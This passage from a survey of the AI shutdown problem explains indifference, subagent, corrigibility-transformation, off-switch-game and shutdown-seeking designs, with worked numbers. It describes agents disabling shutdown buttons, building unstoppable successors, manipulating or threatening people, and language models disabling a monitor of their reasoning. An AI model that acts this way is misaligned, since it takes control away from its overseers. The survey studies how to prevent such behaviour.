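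This matters for the second and third of the five conditions, which forbid preventing a press and causing one. Holtman's proofs cover the first and fifth, showing that the agent acts exactly like an $R_N$-agent before the press and exactly like an $R_S$-agent afterwards. He assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which of the functions is in its core. Whether the agent leaves the button alone depends on how touching it affects the agent's rewards. In one simulation, the agent left the button alone if touching it lowered that step's production by 1%, was indifferent if touching it didn't change production, and pressed or disabled the button if that raised production by 1%. Designers therefore have to make sure that interference always uses up something the agent wants.

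The agent's indifference also leads to waste. In another run, it gave up a step of production to build a better petrol line, which it never used, just before a button press that it could predict exactly.

### Successors and the disputed proof

Under the 2015 correction, an agent lost nothing by letting its shutdown behaviour decay. Holtman proves that his agent does lose something if there is any chance of a press. Suppose it could replace $R_S$ with a different function, $R_S^\Delta$. After a press, its total by its present standards would be

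$$V(R_S, R_S^\Delta x) + V(R_N, R_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x).$$

The first term is how well the altered agent would do by the original $R_S$, and the last term is how well an unaltered agent would have done. The altered agent does worse whenever the change affects its behaviour, so the two terms no longer cancel, and the agent prefers to keep $R_S$.

In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth says that Holtman's design "basically doesn't work". He argues that before anyone presses the button, the agent acts like an $R_N$-maximiser, which has no reason to make its successors stoppable. He suspects that the proof leaves out a term that cancels everything involving $R_S$, though he says he hasn't found the error. A commenter replies that the simulations show otherwise and offers to program any proposed counterexample.

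Each is right about a different kind of successor. If the agent rewrites its own reward function, the terms don't cancel, for the reason just given. If it instead builds a separate machine that ignores the button, the terms do cancel, because the machine does as much damage in the hypothetical case that $f_c$ subtracts as in the real one. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with $f_c$ alone was indifferent between building a second petrol line that it could stop and an equally expensive one that it couldn't. If the stoppable line had cost slightly more, the agent would have had a reason to choose the unstoppable one, as in the machinery example.

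Holtman repairs this by adding a penalty $g_c$ to the normal reward. The agent loses 10,000 whenever an $R_S$-agent in its position could not reach a minimum score. With this penalty, it built the stoppable line. It also gave up a car to protect its electric production line from a later failure, which it had refused to do without the penalty. Holtman proposes as a sixth condition that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

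The penalty solves the problem by giving the agent an incentive in advance to keep its subagents stoppable, but it covers only what $R_S$ measures. Since $R_S$ counts finished cars, the penalty would miss a subagent that makes petrol engines. In such cases, Holtman expects an advanced agent to try to keep control of its subagents anyway, because its own subgoals may change. This is plausible but not part of the proof, so the fourth condition is only partly met.

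A large enough reward can outweigh even the incentive to preserve the reward function. Holtman had a simulated character offer the agent free petrol cars if it would delete $f_c$. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, it took about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to devote excessive resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or to give in to implausible threats to tamper with the function.

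The minus sign in $f_c$ causes one more failure. Holtman discovered it when he could not complete a proof without assuming that nothing in the world responds directly to the agent's reward function. If that assumption is false, the agent can build a device that reads its core and sabotages electric car production if it finds $R_S$ there. The device never activates in reality, because the core contains the combined function. It activates only in the hypothetical case whose value $f_c$ subtracts, and lowering that value increases the compensation. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press to collect the compensation sooner. A revised term removes this incentive by leaving the combined function in the core during the hypothetical calculation, and Holtman can then prove the result without the assumption.

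### Two subagents that must agree

Wentworth and Lorell avoid compensation by building an AI from two subagents. One maximises expected $U_N$ on the assumption $do(\text{not pressed})$, and the other maximises expected $U_S$ on the assumption $do(\text{pressed})$. Both must agree on an action at every step, and if either vetoes it, the AI takes a default action.

Neither subagent has a reason to build the arm, because each plans as though no mechanism could move the button. The $U_N$ subagent prefers machines that don't stop, which it values at 100, to machines that do, which it values at 99. But the $U_S$ subagent compares −1,000 with 0 and vetoes the machines that don't stop. The $U_N$ subagent then accepts the machines that stop if the default action is worth less than 99 to it. For the same reason, the $U_S$ subagent will veto any successor that only pursues $U_N$.

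This is a more direct answer to the fourth condition than Holtman's, because half of the AI always cares about shutdown. But that half, the $U_S$ subagent, can also veto every project, and it loses nothing by doing so if the default is to do nothing and that already counts as an ideal shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that $U_S$ must allow for something better than the default. One reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suggests adding an option that does nothing and gives the $U_S$ subagent one unit of utility, so that it has a reason to bargain.

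How the subagents would bargain is also an open question. The proposal would give most of the bargaining power to the $U_N$ subagent, but one reader objects that either subagent can threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share. Another thinks the subagents would have an incentive to destroy each other before anyone presses the button. A third asks whether the $U_S$ subagent, which is sure that shutdown is coming, would block investments whose benefits come only later. Wentworth replies that this depends on how $U_S$ scores them.

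The intervention also makes the AI bet as if the button's position had nothing to do with what people do. People press buttons for reasons, so the AI will lose money to anyone who knows better. A commenter suggests adding another subagent that trades on accurate probabilities, but doesn't know whether it would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

If the AI works as its designers intend, it meets the second and third conditions because both subagents treat the button as fixed, and the fourth because of the veto. It meets the fifth only in a weaker form, since it pursues $U_N$ subject to that veto. Whether it meets the first is harder to assess, because after a real press the $U_N$ subagent has to keep reasoning from an assumption that its own observations contradict, and the discussion doesn't settle how it should do so. Wentworth and Lorell offer an argument in a toy setting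 rather than a proof like Holtman's.

### Paying for acceptance at the value of refusal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from a definition. An agent has a goal $G$, consisting of a reward function and a discount factor, and people can send it a new goal through designated channels. Let $P$ describe how the world responds to the agent's actions. Let $P_C$ describe the same world, except that in some set $C$ of states the agent keeps its goal whenever such an update would have replaced it. The goal is corrigible if, in every state and for every choice of $C$,

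$$\text{the optimal actions under } P = \text{the optimal actions under } P_C.$$

This condition requires the agent to act the same way whether or not the updates take effect. It rules out resisting an update because its effects would hinder the present goal. Taken literally, it doesn't require the agent to accept updates, since a goal that rewarded the agent for the act of refusing them would also satisfy it. Hudson's construction ensures acceptance separately.

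The construction begins by letting the agent refuse updates for free. Each action $a$ now comes in two versions: $a_0$ refuses any update that arrives during the action, and $a_1$ accepts it. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to give up anything to block the channel. Hudson then replaces the original goal with one that pays

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1].$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the long-run reward that the agent predicts under the original goal if it takes action $a_0$, refuses updates and keeps pursuing $G$. The agent gets a bonus $\delta$, which can be any positive number, for choosing to accept. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent cares only about the reward for its present choice.

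Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go straight there or first detour to a switch that disables the signal. The scores below use invented values and a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
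| Disable the signal first, accept | 9 | 10 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for its choice whether or not a signal arrives. The agent must be short-sighted, because if it cared about future bonuses, it would want to preserve its present goal to keep collecting them. It still makes long-term plans, because the prediction inside its reward extends far into the future.

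Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible for any original goal that doesn't value its own survival. Until the first update request, the agent also does as well by the original goal as the original agent would, provided the world responds only to an agent's actions and not to its goal. This comparison stops at the first request, so it leaves out losses like those of Holtman's agent, which built a line it would never use. Hudson's agent can waste effort in the same way because it plans as though it will refuse every update.

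With these assumptions, the design meets the first, second, third and fifth conditions, as long as blocking the channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. To meet the fourth, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable. A penalty larger than any possible gain then rules out actions that create uncorrectable agents, or agents that would go on to create them. The proof takes the list of those actions as given. Hudson suggests that, for now, it might consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The performance guarantee also applies to the goal with the penalty included, so any work the agent gives up to avoid the penalty doesn't count as a loss.

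### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson's first experiment adapts a test of safe interruptibility, an idea from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If people often interrupt a robot, the interruptions become part of its training, and the robot may learn to avoid the places where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning rules, such as Q-learning, already avoid this bias, and that others need only a small change. As Hudson notes, the approach defines a corrigible policy rather than a corrigible reward, and it works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that understands what the shutdown button does.

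In Hudson's version, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a switch to disable it. Only one tile is a designated shutdown channel. The agent should disable the other tile, leave the designated one alone and accept shutdown there. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. The transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two relevant layouts, about as often as the signal arrived. No other kind reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the designated tile in most runs, the detour that free refusal should prevent.

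In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy of collecting only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for each update worked almost as well as the transformation, but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

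These are small worlds in which Hudson could specify the channel exactly. In larger-scale training, the agent has to learn to make accurate predictions about refusing, even as it refuses less and less. Hudson proposes letting a choice to accept take effect only some of the time early in training. The agent can also learn about both choices at once when no update arrives, because accepting and refusing then lead to the same results. It is less certain whether training would produce a short-sighted agent. Hudson thinks short-sightedness is as reasonable a default as long-term goals, but doesn't claim to know.

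In a third experiment, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it noticed cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases and almost never tried to disguise their reasoning. But the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". The result shows that the models can follow this instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they had been trained to have that goal.

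### Keeping the channel open

In the earlier example of a corroding wire between the button and the agent, Holtman's balancing term gives the agent no reason to repair the wire. He proposes a physical safeguard in which a remote centre regularly sends a signed message that lets the agent keep using $R_N$, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. A broken wire then causes a shutdown. The agent could still forge the messages if it stole the signing key, so people would have to ensure that stealing it takes a lot of resources.

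Wentworth and Lorell's AI has a reason to maintain the wire. Each subagent is sure that the button is in the position it wants, so each wants the rest of the system to read that position correctly. This protects the signal but not the button. In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth confirms that the $U_S$ subagent would not veto removing the button, since it assumes a press either way. The hope is that the $U_N$ subagent won't bother to remove it. If the designers apply the intervention to the signal instead, the subagents have no reason to include the wire when they copy themselves, because each is certain that the signal it wants will arrive.

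None of the three designs gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. An intervention cuts off the causes of the button press, including the people who might press it. Holtman's agent is indifferent to how long people take to notice a problem, and Hudson relies on the original goal to keep the human informed enough to request a shutdown. But that goal may be wrong, so the agent may have no reason to inform people just when they need the information.

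A commenter on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, a related proposal, imagines a more hostile result, in which people see an AI preparing to kill them and want to shut it down. The AI locks the doors to the button, explaining that it cares only about wishes for shutdown that come from an outside intervention, and that these people's wishes have ordinary causes, as every real press does. The three designs above avoid this outcome because they also remove the benefit of blocking a real press, so the agent has no reason to put effort into locking the doors. It could still cut people off from the button by accident, and Hudson lists such side effects among the problems the transformation doesn't solve.

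## Deferring because the human may know better

An indifferent agent gains nothing when people make a good decision about the shutdown button, so it has no reason to keep them informed. An agent might care about their decision if it aimed to satisfy their preferences but wasn't sure what they were. It could then treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

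### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields $U$.
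- It can turn itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or presses the off switch, for 0.

The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's utility. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games, and earlier called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes yields 6, because the human stops every bad action. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting yields

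$$0.6(1-e)\cdot 10 + 0.4e\cdot(-10) = 6 - 10e.$$

This is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4, so the robot will defer even to a human who is wrong a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other options is

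$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

In the example, this is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4, which is also the gap between 6 and 2. The robot leaves its switch alone for the same reason a person looks at free information before choosing.

This works only if the human's answer depends on $U$. If presses were random, waiting would yield a mixture of $U$ and 0, which is never worth more than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the indifference results of the 2015 paper. When the answer does depend on $U$, a press is evidence about the goal, so the robot has a reason to defer and can also correct itself to a limited extent.

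They also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\dot{\pi}$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if presses were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

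If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to 0.95, and the human is wrong 10% of the time, acting yields $0.95 \cdot 10 - 0.05 \cdot 10 = 9$. Waiting yields $0.95 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.05 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 10 = 8.5$, so the robot bypasses the human. At a confidence of 0.6, it would have deferred to the same human, because waiting would yield 5 and acting only 2. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting and has confidence $p$ gets $10(2p-1)$ from acting and $10(p-e)$ from waiting, where $e$ is the human's error rate. It therefore waits only if $e < 1-p$, that is, if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

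Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer to the human but less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

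In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the first example could do this and learn for certain whether the action was good, at a loss of $c$. That plan would yield $6 - c$, while waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time yields 5, so the robot would disable the switch whenever $c$ was below 1.

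The Arbital article on the problem of fully updated deference turns this into a general objection. An AI might think that one of three utility functions is right, and that people's behaviour is evidence about which. If it starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it should conclude that it probably has the wrong function. If it expects the programmers to optimise the right one reasonably well, it should let them shut it down, even if it is a much better optimiser than they are.

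But the AI can do better by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it has learned everything it can about the three functions, and then pursuing the result itself. Once it has fully updated, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

One possible fix is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. This undermines the reason for deferring, which was that people's behaviour tends to serve the right function. Another fix is to give the AI an uncertainty that no observation can resolve. The AI will then average the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, which gives an ordinary fixed utility function. If the AI can't tell whether paperclips or staples are valuable, it will probably prefer a universe with half of each to anything people would do.

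None of this would matter if the AI reliably ended up with the right goal. But programmers also have to specify how the AI learns, and they can get that wrong too. In the 2015 paper's example of the agent that drugs people, more evidence will show the agent which drug satisfies them best, but won't make it doubt that it should maximise satisfaction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, simplifies the objection to the case of an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and unsure only which colour that is.

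Programmers who notice such an error will want to change the AI's rule for learning its goal. The AI judges the change by the rule it already has, so it has the same reason to resist as an agent with a fixed utility function. According to the Arbital article, to accept the change the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong even after it takes this belief into account. The article compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. It offers the comparison only as a possible direction for research.

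### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a case where the programmers have made a mistake. An AI chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which, but the AI considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI value this path at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

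Since both of those figures are higher than 1, the faulty AI takes the risky path whatever the human tells it, and would do so even if it knew $\theta$. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to expected utility. No other case is worth more than 2, so the human does badly on average under any strategy.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. When $\theta$ is 1, the human badly wants to stop the AI, but the faulty AI assigns continuing a value of 54. If the programmers hard-code the response to the button, the human can get an expected utility of 0.9 by ordering the AI onto the safe path and shutting it down if it disobeys. But the faulty AI will avoid the point where the button works if it can find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty AI shut down, but it makes the working AI shut down as well. Together,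 Carey's games violate the first four of the five shutdown conditions.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the AI has the right beliefs about what the human's behaviour reveals. Carey works out only the sign error in detail, but says that a wrong prior (the probabilities the AI starts with) would cause the same problems after trivial changes to the games. Checking for particular errors still leaves the AI incorrigible if it has others. He argues that designers should look for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works. This seems reasonable, since people need a shutdown button most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

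### Misheard answers and private information

An AI with an accurate model may still not defer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.9, and a booking she accepts is worth 45 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 40.5.

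Rob should therefore ask, but asking is better by only 0.5. Neth points out that Rob may not have perfect access to Alice's preferences, for example because a noisy channel can turn a yes into a no. If Rob mishears her with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever she says, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$. Because the advantage of asking is so small, an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking, even if Alice is perfectly rational.

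Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. His proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and so violates the independence axiom, may refuse information because the information might mislead it. Neth answers the objection that designers should avoid building such agents by arguing that many people are averse to risk and might want an AI that shares this attitude.

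Even an expected-utility maximiser may be unsure that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, and an advanced AI would know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Any chance of faulty updating creates some situation in which the AI should refuse free information. The AI is therefore not guaranteed to accept free information, though refusals need not be common. A small chance of faulty updating causes only a small expected loss, so it matters only where the information is worth little. The hotel example suggests that this will happen when the AI is already confident.

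Asking can also be worse than acting when nobody makes any mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study games in which the human and the AI want the same thing but know different facts. In one, the human wants to delete some files, and the AI has code that may or may not suit the human's operating system. The human knows which version the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

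| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should say no on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is then 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The human's answers stay the same, and the expected payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. This is the best plan available, and it has the AI act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

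Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a version of the game with three operating systems, the AI always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the best plan has the AI run one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

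Communication can have the same effect. If the AI can tell the human everything it knows, it can always defer. But when communication is limited, adding a single possible message can change the AI from always asking to almost never asking. This happens partly because a request also conveys information. In the file game, the human can infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. Changing the available messages may make a different plan best, and that plan may involve fewer requests. Garber and colleagues also find that if the human ignores what a request reveals, more information can make the human worse off, which could give the AI a reason to withhold it.

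### Whether a beneficial agent needs to defer

In the file game, the human gains when the AI acts without permission, so it's not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, since a toddler could hardly tell whether the car was driving badly. The researchers also prove that if a robot is certain of the human's utility function, deferring is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. On this view, an agent that is rightly confident that it is beneficial need not defer, because deferring would only let human error make things worse.

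This is a good reply if the robot's confidence is justified, but its designers have to decide whether it is. When the robot that is 95% confident faces a human who is wrong 10% of the time, bypassing the human gains 0.5 if that confidence is accurate. If the action is in fact good only 60% of the time, bypassing the human yields 2 instead of 5, a loss of 3. Designers who can't tell which case they are in should want the robot to wait unless they are more than 6/7 sure that its confidence is accurate. The robot's decision won't reflect their doubts, because it is based on the robot's own 95% estimate.

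### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt ask what would guarantee that an agent benefits the human who oversees it. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and the system then shuts down or keeps running. The response and the shutdown are separate because an agent that has built subagents may agree to stop and be unable to stop them. The human's utility $U$ depends on the result, with 0 as a neutral level, and an agent is beneficial if $E[U] \geq 0$. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

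- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect letting the agent proceed to be worse than shutting it down.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that every such agent is beneficial. Let $x$ stand for what the human knows when deciding, and let $U_{\text{off}}$ be the utility if the system shuts down. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets the shutdown value. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over everything the human might know gives

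$$E[U] = \sum_x P(x)\,E[U \mid x] \;\geq\; \sum_x P(x)\,E[U_{\text{off}} \mid x] = E[U_{\text{off}}] \geq 0,$$

where the last step is caution.

Caution is the least obvious of the three. Suppose an agent has taken over an electricity network and set it up so that the human's expected utility is −50 if the agent keeps running and −100 if it stops. A vigilant human leaves it running. The agent would have obeyed a request to stop, but it has made itself indispensable, and the human is worse off than if the agent had never existed.

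An agent can also be beneficial without being obedient. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks, and they prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent is beneficial. This is a formal counterpart of the rightly confident agent. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still works out whether the user would benefit from more conversation, and it stops when it should.

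The difference appears if the user comes to care only about being obeyed. The chatbot then yields −1, while shutting it down would yield 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any such change in the human's values and behaviour, it leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, provided the human stays as vigilant as before. An agent that only predicts correctly what people want does not give them this protection. This is a better argument for deference than the claim that people usually know best, because it applies even when the agent's current judgement is right.

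They also show that the two kinds of agent often coincide. Suppose a shutdown-aligned agent is cautious, has reliable control over its own shutdown, and doesn't always shut down. If it is also uncertain enough about the human's values, it can stop in the right cases only by making sure the human is vigilant and then following the human's requests. As in the off-switch game, the agent defers because it is uncertain.

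Indifferent agents may lack any of the three properties. An agent that compensates itself for a shutdown may build subagents that keep running, so it may be unable to obey. *Human Control* also examines causal indifference, in which the agent plans both for receiving a shutdown request and for not receiving one, but ignores its own influence on which happens. Such an agent prepares to shut down and avoids building subagents that can't. But it has no incentive to inform the human, so the human may not be vigilant. It also has no incentive to remain dispensable. Carey and Everitt can prove that it is shutdown instructable only by assuming that its best policies ensure vigilance and satisfy caution.

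Carey and Everitt propose imposing the three properties as constraints, so that the agent maximises its task reward only among policies that satisfy them. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If programmers had that function, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan to keep the human vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects to keep the agent cautious. However, their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, which these methods are unlikely to achieve.

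A shutdown-instructable agent can still fall short of the 2015 paper's requirements. It might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue as long as the overall effect was good, so the definition of shutdown instructability permits the manipulation.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. The proof consists of two small examples based on Garber and colleagues' game. In the first, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent asks permission, gets it, and leaves the overseer with −2 instead of −1. In the second, the action is worth a small positive amount and shutdown is worth 0. The agent disables its off switch and acts without asking, which is beneficial but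 violates the conditions on shutdown.

Independence does not contradict the theorem in *Human Control*, because Nayebi's definition of corrigibility includes neither vigilance nor caution. When he adds both as assumptions, his corrigible agent is guaranteed to be beneficial. Neither holds in the first example, where a vigilant overseer would have switched the agent off but still ended up with −1.

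## Making shutdown or correction the only goal

Most of the designs discussed so far give an agent a task and then try to remove its reasons to resist correction. Two other proposals keep the expected-utility maximiser but give it no final goal that could compete with correction. One agent's only final goal is to shut down, and the other's is to keep people able to correct it. Both agents would do useful work, but only as a means to those goals.

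### An agent that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Left alone, such an AI would press its off button and do nothing else. Designers would therefore put obstacles between the AI and the button, and remove them once it had completed tasks for people.

The obstacles also serve as a tripwire. If designers worry that the AI will learn to hack, they can lock the button in a safe that opens only to someone who cracks a code. An AI that can't hack has to earn access by working, but one that learns to hack will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill on anything else. If designers worry that the AI will gain internet access, they could publish the shutdown procedure on a website.

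Goldstein and Robinson consider this tripwire perhaps the biggest of three advantages. The second is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold, and could train the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. The third is that a shutdown goal avoids what they call entrenchment. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips never becomes quite certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep checking and making spares, using more and more resources. A shutdown-seeking AI is off once it succeeds, so it can't do this afterward.

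These advantages depend on giving the AI exactly the right goal, and Goldstein and Robinson list several ways this could go wrong. An AI that wants to press the shutdown button, rather than to shut down, might disable the button so that it can keep pressing it. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. An AI that believes it is identical with all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survives.

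Entrenchment could also happen before shutdown. An AI that thinks it may get only one attempt at shutting down might disempower people first, so that nobody can interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might stop it from disempowering them, which makes trying to shut down directly more reliable. This is a good reply if the AI can easily reach the button, but their proposal works by keeping the button out of reach.

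*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the obstacles into two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach. Engineers make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one deliberately weak and put a simple off button just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should be enough to break out of the inner sandbox. For example, the way out might be a puzzle about other people's beliefs, as long as solving it is easier than manipulating a person. The AI also has a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it can't reach the button.

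The engineers would have to give the inner sandbox the right strength for every dangerous ability, including ones they haven't thought of. They would also have to respond sensibly when the AI shuts down. Conitzer worries that they might just strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, and that doing this repeatedly would defeat the purpose. Even if the design worked at first, it could be dangerous, because people might come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to reach the button.

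The goal also becomes harder to specify once designers ask how the AI should shut down. Conitzer notes that designers don't want the AI to blow up the world to shut itself down, or to release other powerful AIs first to make sure the shutdown succeeds. It should shut down quickly and gracefully, but "gracefully" is about as hard to define as the shutdown utility function $U_S$ in the 2015 model.

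### Threats as a route to shutdown

A shutdown-seeking AI violates the third of the five shutdown conditions by design, because it has an incentive to cause its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes that condition in its statement of the problem. Soares and colleagues objected to shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate or frighten people into shutting them down.

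Goldstein and Robinson give the mild example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing ones so that its users will turn it off. They worry that an AI may do harm to provoke a shutdown, and that people may shut it down so often that it is useless. They answer both worries by treating manipulation as a fault in the obstacles between the AI and shutdown, which designers can correct in the next version because the AI has safely shut itself down. One correction is a "slow shutdown", in which people respond to misbehavior by reducing the AI's computing power until it can barely operate and turn it off completely only later, so that doing the work becomes the better way for the AI to reach shutdown.

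Responding to threats with a slow shutdown deters only an AI that prefers to be off sooner. Suppose an AI can earn a shutdown with a week's work, which succeeds 95% of the time, or get one through threats, which succeed 99% of the time. If its only goal is to be off eventually, it makes threats, and slowing the shutdown doesn't change that unless the delay also lowers their chance of success. People would also have to stick to the policy of shutting it down slowly. If an AI threatens something terrible, they will want it off at once, and the AI can foresee this.

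Goldstein and Robinson accept that manipulation could make the AI less useful, and describe this loss as a "safety tax". To avoid it, they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test a development process, and then building AIs with other goals for deployment. But they acknowledge that the deployed AIs would have no tripwire.

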